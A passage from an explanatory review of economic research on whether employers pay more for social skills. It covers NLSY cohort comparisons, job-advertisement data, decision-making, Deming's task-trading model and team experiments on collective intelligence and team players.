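Data from 2014 partly address the objection. That year, the NLSY79 asked its members the same two personality questions that the NLSY97 uses, about how "extraverted, enthusiastic" and how "reserved, quiet" they consider themselves. Kim and Kwon, as well as Frisvold and Kim, use the answers to build a matching measure for the older cohort, and Frisvold and Kim report that their main results hold, with slightly larger coefficients. However, the older cohort answered at an average age of about 52, long after earning the wages in the study. A successful career may make people more outgoing, which would inflate the older cohort's return and make the increase look too small. Personality may also change over the decades, which would make the older measure less accurate and the increase look too large. Frisvold and Kim prefer the original questions because of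 these problems.

Even if both cohorts had answered identical questions at the same age, their social skills could have developed differently afterwards. Lochner and colleagues find that young people's early jobs changed a great deal between the cohorts. Between the ages of 17 and 26, the NLSY97 cohort had nearly three times as much experience in sales jobs as the older cohort, 54 per cent more in professional jobs and 23 per cent more in management. If outgoing teenagers now learn more about dealing with people at work, their pay advantage could grow without employers paying more for any given level of social skill.

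The two-question measure also affects the claim that workers earn extra for having both social and cognitive skills. Deming finds this extra reward in the NLSY79 when he uses the full measure, which includes clubs and sports, but in the cohort comparison it is close to zero in both surveys. He explains that the reward is about 30 per cent smaller when he looks only at ages 25 to 33, and about 50 per cent smaller when he uses only self-rated sociability. Weinberger's measure of social skill relied on activities similar to the ones he had to drop. The cohort comparison therefore does not support her finding that the extra reward has grown, but it is also a weak test of it.

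### Did the return to cognitive skill really fall?

Both surveys gave the same kind of cognitive test, so differences in the questions are less of a concern than differences in who took it. Hellerstein and colleagues argue that the return fell for white men largely because the distribution of scores changed. The average and spread of scores barely changed between the cohorts, but the lowest scores fell. For white men, the score at the first percentile dropped from 104 to 94.

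This matters because a regression squeezes the whole relationship between scores and pay into one number. That number is a weighted average:

β = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Each b is the extra pay associated with moving from one score to the next. The weights, w, add up to 1 and depend only on how scores are distributed. The younger cohort has more people at very low scores, so its weights shift towards the bottom. Among white men in that cohort, pay hardly rose with scores between about the 5th and 20th percentiles, so the extra weight on that range lowers the average.

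Hellerstein and colleagues then ask what the younger cohort's return would have been with the older cohort's distribution of scores. Their results, for workers aged 25 to 39, give the percentage rise in pay for each extra point on the test:

| | NLSY79 | NLSY97 | NLSY97 with the 1979 distribution of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.689 |
| White women | 0.830 | 0.789 | 0.702 |

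Adjusting for the changing distribution of scores removes the fall in cognitive returns for white men, but it creates a larger fall for white women, who had hardly any to begin with. The changing distribution therefore can't explain the fall in general. Even for men, an extra point at the bottom of the scale raised pay by less than it had for the older cohort, so the finding suggests that the fall occurred among low-scoring men, not that it never happened.

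They also argue that rising rewards for skill may have changed the distribution of skill. In the 1980s and early 1990s, when the NLSY97 cohort were children, growing rewards for education gave parents good reason to invest in their children's skills. But pay was falling for the poorest parents, and some could not afford to invest. In a simple simulation, when returns rise and 5 per cent of families cannot meet a fixed cost, average skill increases and the tail of low scores lengthens, much like in the real data.

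The return to cognitive skills also depends on the state of the economy. Frisvold and Kim find that during recessions, wages rose by 3.8 per cent in the older cohort and 7.7 per cent in the younger one for men whose cognitive skills were one standard deviation above average. They link this to training, since employers gave more of it to workers with high cognitive skills in recessions after 2000. The return to social skills didn't change significantly in recessions. So although the average return to cognitive skills was lower in the younger cohort, these skills were especially valuable during recessions.

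Lochner and colleagues infer skill from pay rather than from test scores. They use the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a US survey that has followed families since 1968, to study men who earn more or less than their education, experience and race would predict. If the same men are still ahead of their peers many years later, lasting differences in skill are a likely reason. When the pay gap between the higher and lower earners shrinks, either their skills have converged or employers are paying less for the difference. Repeated memory tests on older men show little sign of convergence, because growth in skill was unrelated to its level six years earlier. Lochner and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap shrank because employers paid less for skill. They find that the return to these unobserved skills was stable until the mid-1980s, fell considerably in the late 1980s and 1990s, and then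 levelled off. On this evidence, much of the fall between the two NLSY cohorts happened before 2000.

They also find very similar long-run declines in the return to skill for men in cognitive, routine and social occupations. Growing demand for social skills might have made the return fall less in social occupations, but the skill in this study is a mixture of everything lasting about a worker that the survey doesn't record. The return to social skill in the NLSY is small enough to have risen while the return to the mixture fell. The occupational estimates also rely on men who stay in the same type of occupation, so they miss the gains from moving into social occupations. Deming, and Kim and Kwon, both find that these gains have grown.

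## What do job advertisements show?

Between 1970 and 2000, words such as "teamwork" and "communication" became almost five times as common in American newspaper job advertisements, and most of the increase occurred within job titles. Words about computers became nearly four times as common. Advertisements show changes within jobs that fixed occupation scores miss, because employers rewrite job descriptions as jobs change.

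### How researchers turn advertisements into data

Much of the research on online advertisements uses data from Burning Glass Technologies, a US firm that collects postings from about 40,000 job boards and company websites. Employers often post the same vacancy in several places, so the firm removes duplicates. Its software records the job title, occupation, employer and location, along with any education and experience the employer requires. It also searches the text for thousands of predefined skills and allows for different wordings, so an advertisement that mentions the "ability to work as a team" counts as a request for teamwork.

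This produces more than 10,000 different keywords and phrases, which researchers must sort into a few groups. Some do it by hand, guided by earlier research on tasks. Others use a statistical procedure that groups the keywords employers tend to use together. With either method, some keywords are hard to classify. "Problem solving", for example, could count as a cognitive skill or as part of making decisions.

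Researchers can measure either the share of advertisements with at least one keyword from a group or the number of keywords per 1,000 words of text. The share is easier to interpret, but it rises when advertisements get longer, even if employers want the same skills. If a keyword makes up one word in every 1,000, a 50-word advertisement has about a 5 per cent chance of including it, and a 300-word advertisement has about a 26 per cent chance. This matters when comparing newspaper advertisements with online ones, which have more space.

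### Professional jobs, 2010 to 2015

Deming and Kahn (2018), in *Skill Requirements across Firms and Labor Markets*, used nearly 45 million online advertisements for professional jobs in the United States, such as those for managers, engineers, teachers and nurses. These advertisements made up about 60 per cent of the Burning Glass database, which covers professional jobs best. They counted an advertisement as requiring one of their ten skills if it had at least one keyword for that skill.

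| Skill | Examples of keywords | Share of advertisements (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Problem solving, research, analytical, statistics | 37 |
| Social | Communication, teamwork, collaboration, negotiation | 36 |
| Specific software | Java, SQL, Python | 32 |
| Character | Organised, detail-oriented, time management | 30 |
| General computing | Spreadsheets, common software | 29 |
| Writing | Writing | 20 |
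| Customer service | Customer, sales, client, patient | 20 |
| Financial | Budgeting, accounting, cost | 16 |
| People management | Supervisory, leadership, mentoring | 15 |
| Project management | Project management | 12 |

About 21 per cent of advertisements required both cognitive and social skills. If employers had chosen the two independently, the figure would have been about 13 per cent.

Only 13 per cent of the advertisements stated the pay, so Deming and Kahn could not compare the pay of individual jobs. Instead, they used a government survey of employers to find the average pay for each occupation in each metropolitan area. Computer programmers, for instance, earned about 25 per cent more in Washington, DC, than in Manchester, New Hampshire, and 35 per cent of advertisements for programmers in Washington required social skills, against 21 per cent in Manchester. But Washington is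 also a more expensive city with a more educated workforce. To allow for such differences, Deming and Kahn estimate, in simplified form:

log wage = b₁ × cognitive + b₂ × social + b₃ × both + controls

Each skill term is the share of an occupation's advertisements in a city that require the skill. The controls include the city, the detailed occupation, the mix of industries, the other eight skills, and the education and experience that employers ask for. Controlling for the city removes pay differences that affect all of its workers, such as those due to the cost of living. Controlling for the occupation removes the usual pay gap between, say, programmers and nurses.

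With these controls, a 10 percentage point rise in the share of advertisements requiring only cognitive skills is associated with 0.5 per cent higher pay. The figure is 0.2 per cent for advertisements requiring only social skills, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For advertisements requiring both, it is 1.4 per cent, about twice the sum of the other two. Most of the pay premium is therefore in jobs that require both types of skill.

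The premium is small once controls are added. In a version that leaves out "both" and does not control for occupation, industry or city, a 10-point rise in the share of advertisements requiring social skills is associated with 4.3 per cent higher pay. With the controls, the figure is 0.5 per cent. Most of the larger figure therefore comes from the occupations and cities where employers ask for social skills.

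Deming and Kahn favour the explanation that the work itself differs. A programmer in Washington may also advise clients or oversee colleagues, which makes the job more productive. But Deming and Kahn cannot observe the work, and successful firms may just write more detailed advertisements. For most of the skills, the firm that posted an advertisement explains nearly 30 per cent of the variation in whether it mentions the skill, while occupation typically explains between 2 and 8 per cent. Some of the variation between firms may come from how they write advertisements.

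Deming and Kahn average all six years together, so their study compares cities and firms but not earlier and later years. It shows that cognitive and social skills go together in better-paid jobs. It cannot show whether employers increasingly wanted social skills, or whether the premium for combining the two was growing.

### Newspaper advertisements, 1950 to 2000

Atalay and colleagues provide the longest record of change, using 7.8 million advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*. Working from scanned pages, they had to separate job advertisements from those for shops and property, find where each one began and ended, and correct scanning errors.

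Atalay and colleagues also had to account for changes in language over fifty years. Employers came to prefer "innovative" to "creative", for example, so counting either word alone would give a false trend. The researchers added synonyms to their lists using a language model that treats words as similar if they tend to appear near the same other words. Because the model can also pair words with different meanings, they repeated the analysis with the original lists and reached the same conclusions.

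| Type of task | Examples of words | Mentions per 1,000 words, 1950 | Mentions per 1,000 words, 2000 | Share of change within job titles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytic | Analyse, design, plan, research | 2.9 | 5.5 | 83 |
| Nonroutine interactive | Advise, coordinate, negotiate, sell, teach | 5.0 | 7.1 | 84 |
| Routine cognitive | Bookkeeping, calculating, measuring | 2.0 | 0.9 | 86 |
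| Routine manual | Operating, controlling, equipping | 0.9 | 0.1 | 91 |

The last column comes from splitting the change in each type of task into two parts:

total change = Σ (share of jobs in 1950 × change in mentions) + Σ (change in share of jobs × mentions in 2000)

The change in mentions of tasks has two parts, each summed over all job titles. The first is how much mentions would have changed if every job title had kept its 1950 share of employment. The second comes from some job titles growing and others shrinking. Across all types of task, the first part accounts for 88 per cent of the change.

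Deming's fixed occupation scores can detect only shifts in employment between occupations. They would miss, for example, that advertisements for managers increasingly emphasised building teams, coaching and dealing with customers. They would also miss that advertisements for machinists hardly ever mentioned computer-controlled machine tools before 1980, but mentioned them 1.7 times per 1,000 words in the 1990s.

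Whether demand for social skills grew faster than demand for analytical skills depends on which words are counted. In the table, analytic words rose by 92 per cent and interactive words by 42 per cent. But when Atalay and colleagues used Deming and Kahn's keywords, social words rose more than sixfold, from 0.3 to 1.9 per 1,000, while cognitive words rose only from 1.0 to 1.5. Computer words rose about twelvefold, from 0.4 to 4.9.

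The two lists disagree because interactive tasks include selling, advertising and managing, which employers already mentioned often in 1950. Deming and Kahn's social keywords include "teamwork" and "collaboration", and nearly all the growth in their use came after 1970. Some of that growth may reflect a real move towards teamwork, and some may reflect a change in how employers describe work that people were already doing together. On either list, employers asked for more analytical work as well as more social work before 2000, which fits the census evidence that growth in mathematical work stalled only around 2000.

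### Teamwork and technical skills in online advertisements

*What Skills Pay More?* (Josten, Krause and colleagues, 2024) covers the years after that stall, comparing advertisements for US professionals from 2014–2015 with others from 2018 to early 2020. The researchers took the advertisements from company websites and used a statistical procedure to sort the keywords into nine groups. The two soft-skill groups are "collaborative leader", which includes negotiation and strategic thinking, and "interpersonal and organised", which includes time management. The other seven are analytical or technical.

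Employers mentioned both kinds of soft skill more often in the later period, but the two kinds were not both associated with higher pay. Josten and colleagues match advertisements to average pay by occupation and state, and estimate how much pay differs when the share of advertisements mentioning a skill is 10 percentage points higher.

| Skill group | Difference in pay, 2014–2015 | Difference in pay, 2018 to early 2020 |
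|---|---|---|
| Collaborative leader | Not significant | +0.3% |
| Interpersonal and organised | −0.4% | −0.7% |
| Research | +0.4% | +0.6% |
| Programming | −1.0% | −1.1% |
| Big data | +1.9% | −1.2% |
| Cloud computing | +0.6% | −0.4% |
| Machine learning | Not yet in advertisements | +5.8% |

Machine learning rose far more than collaborative leadership, both in how often employers mentioned it and in pay. Employers therefore wanted more technical skill as well as more social skill, but the technical skills that raised pay changed within a few years. Deming and Noray found the same pattern of fast obsolescence in the careers of STEM graduates.

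Josten and colleagues suggest that the figure for programming is negative because employers take the ability for granted in the best programming jobs and mention it only when they want mid-level coders. The figure doesn't mean that being able to program lowers a person's pay.

Josten and colleagues also find that collaborative leadership and research skills pay more in combination. The extra pay for a 10-point rise in the combination was close to zero in 2014–2015 and 1.8 per cent in the later period. This is some evidence that the reward for combining social and cognitive skills was growing, which Deming and Kahn's cross-section can't show. But Josten and colleagues used a statistical procedure to choose this pair from many, so the result is more likely to be due to chance than if they had chosen the pair in advance.

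Studies of single industries and fields give mixed results. Lyu and Liu (2021), cited in *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026), found growing demand for collaboration, communication and people management in the US energy industry. In computer science, however, *Uncovering the Skillsets Required in Computer Science Jobs Using Social Network Analysis* (2023) finds that the share of advertisements mentioning general skills, such as teamwork, communication, English and planning, fell from 87.3 per cent in 2019 to 82.6 per cent in 2023. The share mentioning software development fell further, from 79.4 to 70.8 per cent. Both shares may have fallen because employers wrote shorter advertisements or because the researchers collected a different mix of them, so the decline is weak evidence of lower demand for either kind of skill.

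Studies limited to professionals may also miss the jobs that changed most. In *Occupational Skill Compositions and the Values of Skills*, Steffen analyses 200 million US postings from 2010 to 2020 and finds that skill requirements changed more in low- and medium-wage occupations than in high-wage ones. Tong, Wu and Evans (2021) state a similar conclusion in the title of their study of 167 million postings, *Low-skilled Occupations Face the Highest Upskilling Pressure*. Neither result shows that the change was towards social skills.

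### Social skill or decision-making?

Some of the demand that economists attribute to social skills may be demand for people who can make decisions. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, Deming (2021) combines the newspaper data for 1960 to 2000 with Burning Glass data for 2007 to 2019, and weights the advertisements to match the occupations people held. He searches them for words such as "decision-making", "problem-solving", "judgment", "planning" and "prioritizing".

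The share of jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 per cent in 1960 to 34 per cent in 2018, and nearly half of the increase came after 2007. Controlling for occupation reduces the increase only slightly, so most of it took place within occupations. Leaving out managers also makes little difference.

The increase before 2007 is less certain, because it spans the move from newspaper to online advertisements. Deming measures the share of jobs that require decision-making, which tends to rise as advertisements get longer. The later growth is measured entirely from online data, so the move can't explain it, but changes in which jobs employers post online could.

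Decision-making overlaps with both cognitive and social skills. Deming and Kahn use "problem solving" as a keyword for cognitive skills, and Deming also uses it as one for decision-making. The occupations that rank highest for decision-making are all managerial, and managers also spend much of their time negotiating and coordinating. Managers and related occupations received 15 per cent of all US pay in 1960, a share that rose to 32 per cent. That growth is evidence of demand for social skill, for judgment, or for both.

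Some jobs require social skills but relatively little decision-making. Waiters, personal service workers and entertainment attendants deal with people all day, but their jobs rank lowest for decision-making. Salespeople outside retail have to persuade customers and earn above-median pay, yet their jobs also rank fairly low. Social skills can therefore be valuable in jobs with few open-ended decisions, and a job can involve constant contact with people without being well paid.

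The two skills may also pay off at different ages. In the 2017 data, earnings after age 35 grew twice as fast in occupations that require a lot of decision-making as in those that require little. Deming attributes this to people making better decisions as they see more cases, which takes longer in unpredictable work. Employers seem to agree, since decision-making appears in 22 per cent of advertisements that ask for no experience and 50 per cent of those that ask for five years. The comparison of the NLSY79 and NLSY97 cohorts stops at age 33, so it would miss most of any reward for judgment that builds up with experience.

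The evidence suggests that employers pay more for leadership, the ability to decide what to do and get others to do it, than for other social skills. Josten and colleagues find a growing pay premium for collaborative leadership but not for interpersonal and organisational skills. *Identifying the Multiple Skills in SBTC* finds that pay rose in jobs that rely on leadership but not in those that rely on cooperation.

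Gunther, Leiden and Nania (2025), in *Decision Skills in the Workforce*, find that 41 per cent of 6.8 million US postings from 2022 to 2024 mention decision-making skills. Their definition includes risk analysis and strategic thinking, so the figure does not continue Deming's series, and the difference from its 34 per cent may not reflect growth.

### Biases in advertisement data

Employers often leave out skills that they take for granted. In Deming and Kahn's data, 33 per cent of advertisements for computer programmers mention social skills, compared with 29 per cent for lawyers and 25 per cent for registered nurses. Nurses probably need at least as much social skill as programmers, but hospitals can assume that applicants expect to deal with patients, while a software firm that wants a programmer to meet clients has to say so. Comparing advertisements within the same occupation, as Deming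 and Kahn do, removes much of this problem.

Employers can also list skills they don't much care about, since adding "good communication skills" to an advertisement is easy. They are freer to add requirements when many people are looking for work, as was the case after the 2008 recession. The link between pay and the combination of cognitive and social skills suggests that the keywords carry some information, but it doesn't show that every mention reflects a real need.

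The words employers use in advertisements also change with fashion. Counting synonyms helps when employers replace one word with another, but not when they start describing the same job in more flattering terms. Atalay and colleagues note that a constant amount of exaggeration would not affect their trends but a growing amount would, and they have no way to measure it.

The mix of advertisements also changes. Newspapers carried too few advertisements for construction and production jobs, and online postings do not perfectly represent employment even among professionals. Interruptions in the data can look like changes in demand. *Generative-AI and the transformation of workforce* (2026) reports that mentions of every category of skill drop in 2021, and attributes this to reduced data availability during the pandemic. A fall in every category at once suggests that the data have changed, since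 demand for all skills is unlikely to fall together.

Atalay and colleagues tested their newspaper data for this kind of bias. Advertisements for jobs in New York and Boston differ only slightly from those elsewhere, by at most 0.05 standard deviations on each type of task. Advertisements also describe new vacancies, not existing jobs, so jobs with high turnover appear too often. When Atalay and colleagues adjusted for this by estimating the stock of existing jobs, more than four-fifths of the change still came from within job titles.

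The best check on the trend is data that do not come from advertisements. *Skill dependencies uncover nested human capital* (2023) finds in O*NET data that occupations on average used negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness at a higher level in 2019 than in 2005. O*NET draws on surveys of workers, who are not trying to attract applicants, although fashion may also influence their answers.

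## Why would social skills make a worker more productive?

Deming argues that social skills make it easier for people to divide up their work. Two colleagues who are good at different things can produce more if each does what they do best, but they lose part of the gain to explaining, checking and misunderstanding one another, and people with better social skills lose less. Deming builds this idea into a small model adapted from international trade theory and tests its predictions using data on workers' pay. Experiments with randomly assigned teams separately test whether some people make their colleagues more productive.

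### Trading tasks

The nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo explained why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Each country makes the goods in which its advantage is largest, or its disadvantage smallest, and buys the rest. Deming's model applies this idea to workers, who trade tasks instead of goods.

A job consists of a very large number of tasks, each labelled with a number i between 0 and 1. A worker's output of task i is

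y(i) = A × α(i) × l(i)

A is cognitive skill, which raises the worker's output in every task by the same proportion. α(i) is how good the worker is at task i, so two people with the same A can have different strengths. l(i) is the time the worker spends on task i, out of one unit in total. The final product is a geometric average of the output from all the tasks, so a worker who neither does a task nor gets it from somebody else produces nothing.

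Deming puts the tasks in order, starting with the one in which worker 1 has the greatest advantage over worker 2. The ratio of their productivity in task i is

γ(i) = (A₁/A₂) × exp(θ(1 − 2i))

θ is task dispersion, or how much a worker's productivity varies from one task to the next. If θ is zero, the abler worker is better at everything by the same ratio, there is nothing to gain from trading, and the model reduces to the standard one in which output is skill times hours. If the two workers have equal cognitive skill and θ is 1, worker 1 is 2.7 times as productive as worker 2 at one end of the range, equally productive in the middle, and 0.37 times as productive at the other end. At θ = 2, the gap at each end widens to a factor of 7.4.

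Social skill determines how much the workers lose when they trade. Trade economists call such a loss an iceberg cost, as if part of the cargo melted on the way. Each worker has a social skill S between 0 and 1, and the share of traded output that survives is S* = S₁ × S₂. Two workers with an S of about 0.82 each keep two-thirds of what they exchange. Deming suggests thinking of S as the probability that a worker correctly tells a colleague what she is good at. S can also measure flexibility, because a worker with a very low S does the same mix of tasks whoever her colleague is.

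Communication is not itself a task in Deming's model. If two people produce the same amount and one of them needs more meetings to do it, that person has less social skill. McCann, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Becker Meets Ricardo*, had already modelled people with more social skill as coordinating specialised workers more efficiently. In a later version, as Deming describes it, some workers become managers who only communicate, so the communication skills of the rest of the team do not matter, whereas in Deming's model social skill matters for every worker who trades tasks.

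### How much each worker does alone

Suppose the two workers have the same cognitive skill and therefore earn the same wage. If S* is two-thirds, a third of anything worker 1 buys from worker 2 disappears, so she buys a task only if worker 2 is more than 1.5 times as productive at it as she is. That is true of every task beyond a cut-off, iH. Worker 2 makes the same calculation and buys every task before a lower cut-off, iL. The cut-offs satisfy

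γ(iH) = S* and γ(iL) = 1/S*

Between them is a band of tasks in which neither worker has enough of an advantage to cover the loss, so both do these tasks for themselves. Dividing one equation by the other gives exp(2θ(iL − iH)) = S*², and taking logarithms gives the width of the band:

iH − iL = −ln S* / θ

The same formula holds when the workers differ in cognitive skill, because the ratio of their wages cancels out. The band narrows when social skill improves or when tasks vary more. If the formula gives a width of 1 or more, the workers do not trade.

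For each task she buys, worker 1 ends up with S*/γ(i) times as much as she would have made herself. Averaging this over all tasks, in logarithms, gives her output relative to working alone:

gain from trade = exp(θ(1 − iH)²)

This simplifies an expression that Deming derives in his appendix. He illustrates the band with S* = 2/3 for θ = 1 and θ = 2, and the other values in this table also come from his formulas.

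| Share of traded output that survives (S*) | Tasks each does alone, θ = 1 | Gain over working alone, θ = 1 | Tasks each does alone, θ = 2 | Gain over working alone, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.41 | 9% | 0.20 | 37% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 16% | 0.11 | 48% |
| 1 (no loss) | 0 | 28% | 0 | 65% |

With S* = 2/3 and θ = 1, worker 1 does the tasks from 0 to 0.70 and worker 2 does those from 0.30 to 1, so both do 41% of the tasks. Doubling θ halves this overlap.

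Raising S* from 2/3 to 0.8 increases output by 6.5 per cent at θ = 1 and by 8.0 per cent at θ = 2, so social skill raises output more where tasks vary more. The difference is modest, given that θ has doubled. A 1 per cent rise in S* increases each worker's output by iL per cent, where iL is the share of tasks each worker buys. That share is 0.30 at θ = 1 and 0.40 at θ = 2, and it can never exceed one half. The difference is much bigger when one of the jobs is very routine. At θ = 0.4 and S* = 2/3, the workers do not trade, so a slight improvement in social skill does not raise output. A rise in θ would therefore increase the return to social skill most in jobs that started out fairly routine.

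Cognitive skill and social skill are complements in the model because a worker with a higher A has more to trade. For example, if two workers would produce $20 and $40 an hour alone, and each is paired with an equally able colleague, then at θ = 1 the rise in S* from 2/3 to 0.8 is worth $1.41 an hour to the first and $2.82 to the second.

Each worker's social skill benefits both members of a pair. Since S* is a single number for the pair, partners with equal cognitive skill earn the same wage even if one communicates far better than the other. Deming recognises that this spillover makes it impossible to measure the return to skill precisely without knowing the skills of people's colleagues, and surveys such as the NLSY79 follow individuals rather than teams.

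Deming's model describes only one way social skills could raise pay. They could also raise pay because employers simply prefer outgoing people, or because outgoing people learn faster on the job. Although the model involves two colleagues, Deming argues that it also fits teaching, consulting, health care and legal work, where the worker and the client produce the result together.

### Testing the model on workers' pay

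The model predicts that both skills raise pay and that each makes the other more valuable. It also predicts that people with better social skills will work in less routine jobs, and that moving into such jobs will raise pay, especially for workers with good social skills. Deming tests these predictions on about 126,000 yearly wage reports from 11,050 members of the NLSY79. Nobody has measured task dispersion (θ) directly for real jobs, so he uses the O*NET routineness score instead, reasoning that a job with a fixed, correct way of doing things has little task dispersion.

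Workers whose social skills are one standard deviation higher earn 10.7 per cent more per hour on average. Controlling for scores on a cognitive test reduces this difference to 5.5 per cent, so about half of the original difference arises because sociable people also tend to score higher on the test. A standard deviation of cognitive skill is associated with 20.6 per cent higher pay.

Cognitive and social skills also reinforce each other. An extra standard deviation of social skill raises pay by about 4.9 per cent for someone with average cognitive skill, 6.8 per cent for someone one standard deviation above average, and 3.0 per cent for someone one standard deviation below. Deming checks whether this happens only because both scores are noisy measures of one general ability. If they were, cognitive skill should interact in the same way with his measure of noncognitive skill (self-esteem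 and sense of control), and it doesn't.

This evidence is weaker than it first looks. When Deming controls for years of education, the extra reward for having both skills falls from 1.9 to about 1 percentage point and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Deming also reports results for separate groups of workers:

| Group | Extra pay for having both skills (percentage points) |
|---|---|
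| Men | 3.2 |
| Women | 0.4 |
| White workers | 2.3 |
| Nonwhite workers | −1.0 |
| Some college education | 2.1 |
| No college education | −0.2 |

The figures for women, nonwhite workers and people who did not attend college are not distinguishable from zero. Social skill on its own has a positive return in all six groups, but there is no obvious reason in the model why it should reinforce cognitive skill for men and not for women.

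The model makes the two skills complements in dollars, but in percentages their effects just add together. In the example above, the rise in S* increases output by 6.5 per cent for both the $20 worker and the $40 worker. Deming finds a positive interaction in both dollars and percentages, though it is stronger in dollars. The dollar result fits the model, but it would also fit any theory in which each skill raises pay by a fixed percentage. The model does not predict the percentage result.

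The evidence better supports the prediction about which jobs people choose. Among workers with the same cognitive skill and education, those whose social skills are one standard deviation higher work in jobs that are 1.9 percentiles less routine and 2.1 percentiles more social. When Deming also holds constant how much reasoning and number work a job requires, workers with higher cognitive skill tend to be in more routine jobs, and workers with higher social skill in less routine ones. This fits the idea that people with high cognitive skill but weak social skills end up in work they can do by following rules.

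### Pay and routine jobs

The results for people who change jobs fit the model least well. In the worked example, a worker who moves from a job with θ = 1 to one with θ = 2 gains a lot, whatever her social skill. Deming therefore expects people to earn more when they move into less routine work. Instead, he finds that pay rises by about 1.4 per cent when the same person moves to a job that is 10 percentiles more routine. One possible reason is that the routineness score partly measures how automated a job is, and working with more machinery may raise a worker's pay.

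People with good social skills gain less than others from moving into routine work, as the model predicts. But this difference shrinks almost to zero when Deming controls for the social content of the job. The extra reward for social skill in jobs that O*NET rates as highly social remains, though any theory in which a skill pays more where people use it would predict that. The model's more distinctive prediction is the link between social skill and routineness, which the test doesn't support. The test isn't decisive because jobs' scores for routineness and social content are strongly correlated.

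Moving into a more social job raises pay, but the size of the gain is unclear. In his text, Deming reports a gain of 3.9 per cent for a 10-percentile move, and 8.9 per cent for someone whose social skill is one standard deviation above average. The coefficients in his table imply gains of about 0.4 and 0.9 per cent, because his appendix equates one unit of the job score with 10 percentiles. In the same estimates, cognitive skill increases the gain by more than twice as much as social skill does.

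These results count against the alternative theory that outgoing people simply enjoy social work and accept lower pay to do it. If that were the full explanation, workers who moved into social jobs should take a pay cut. Deming also finds that social skill has no larger return in mathematical jobs, so the higher return in social jobs is not just a reward for complex work.

### Are some groups better at everything?

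Researchers cannot tell from pay data how a sociable worker raises output, so they have put people into teams and measured what the teams produce. In the best-known experiment, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). The groups worked on puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming.

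Groups that did well on one kind of task tended to do well on the others. A single statistical factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores, and the researchers called it collective intelligence, by analogy with general intelligence in individuals. It correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher when their members did well on the eyes test (judging emotions from photographs of eyes), when they shared the talking more equally, and when they included more women.

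*g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies with 1,359 groups. Every attempt by researchers independent of Woolley failed partly or completely to reproduce the single factor for collective intelligence, while every attempt that involved her or her collaborators succeeded. Across the studies, a group's performance on a later task correlated at 0.26 with its collective intelligence and at only 0.06 with its members' average intelligence. The second figure rests on five samples, however, and about 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably. Three earlier meta-analyses of group performance had put the correlation with average intelligence at 0.28.

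Some critics think that collective intelligence is mostly individual intelligence. According to Rowe, Hattie and Munro's *High-performing teams* (2024), Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro also ran their own test on a small sample of 85 students in 29 groups, and found that two factors fitted the results better than one. They discuss the strongest evidence on the other side, a meta-analysis by Riedl and colleagues of 22 studies and 1,356 groups, which confirms the single factor. However, it includes only studies that used the collaborators' own online test, and leaves out the published studies that disagree.

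Barlow and Dennis studied groups that worked together online. In the LSE blog post *Do groups of smart people perform better than groups of less intelligent people?*, they conclude that performance depends more on the task and on how the group communicates than on intelligence or a general group ability.

The larger problem with using collective intelligence to judge whether social skills make a worker productive is that it is a property of a group. Nobody can tell from a group's high score which member was responsible, or whether those particular people just happened to get on.

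### Finding the team players

In *Team Players*, Weidmann and Deming (2021) first tested 255 people alone on three tasks: memorising words, pictures and stories; finding the highest value of a hidden mathematical function by guessing; and completing visual patterns. They then randomly assigned each person to three or four different three-person teams, 343 teams in all, which did group versions of the same tasks.

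In simplified form, the method is:

team's score = k × members' own scores on that task + surplus

team player index = average surplus of the teams a person joined

k is how strongly members' own ability on a task raises their team's score. A surplus in a single team could come from any of its members or from the mix. A person whose teams keep beating their predicted scores, with different colleagues each time, is probably the cause. Adding a chess grandmaster to a chess team would raise its score but not its surplus, because the prediction already allows for the grandmaster's skill.

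Some people consistently produced a surplus. A person one standard deviation higher on the index raised the team's performance by 0.13 standard deviations, about 65 per cent of the effect of a one standard deviation increase in skill at the task itself. Weidmann and Deming simulated 5,000 other allocations of people to teams, and only 2.6 per cent produced an effect that large by chance.

The score on the eyes test was the only characteristic that predicted who was a team player, and the correlation was modest (0.16). The correlation with IQ was 0.05, and the researchers found no significant link with age, gender, education or ethnicity. IQ still helped teams, but almost entirely by making people better at the task.

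Personality did not predict it either. The correlation with extraversion was −0.02, and the margin of error rules out anything much above 0.1. This is a problem for the evidence on pay, which relies largely on people's own ratings of how outgoing they are. Outgoing people may earn more for reasons largely unrelated to making a team work better, such as being more willing to ask for a raise or more comfortable with customers.

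Weidmann and Deming also claim that social skill predicts team performance about as well as IQ, but this claim is less secure. They tested it with a code-breaking task that they had not used to build the index. Teams did 0.21 standard deviations better for each standard deviation of average social skill (measured by the index and the eyes test combined) and 0.22 better for each standard deviation of average IQ. But only 85 teams did this task, and each estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so the true effects could differ widely. In the test they had registered in advance, which used the index alone, the effect of social skill was 0.15 and not statistically significant.

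### Better coordination or more effort?

If Deming's model is right, team players should help by getting each job to the person who is best at it. Weidmann and Deming tested this directly with the memory task. Each team had 40 seconds to remember words, pictures and stories, so it made sense for each member to take one category. Members had already been told which category they were best at. Teams that divided the work more efficiently did slightly better, but teams with more social skill were no better at choosing an efficient division. Weidmann and Deming also found no sign that social skill was worth more to people with higher cognitive skill.

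There is some evidence that team players make others try harder. Teams with a strong team player rushed the visual puzzles 5 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for other teams. Teams that rushed, meaning they handed in their answers with more than 15 seconds to spare, answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 63 per cent for the rest. In the memory task, members of most teams studied separate material and could not help one another remember it, but people still scored 0.09 standard deviations higher when their teammates' average score on the eyes test was one standard deviation higher.

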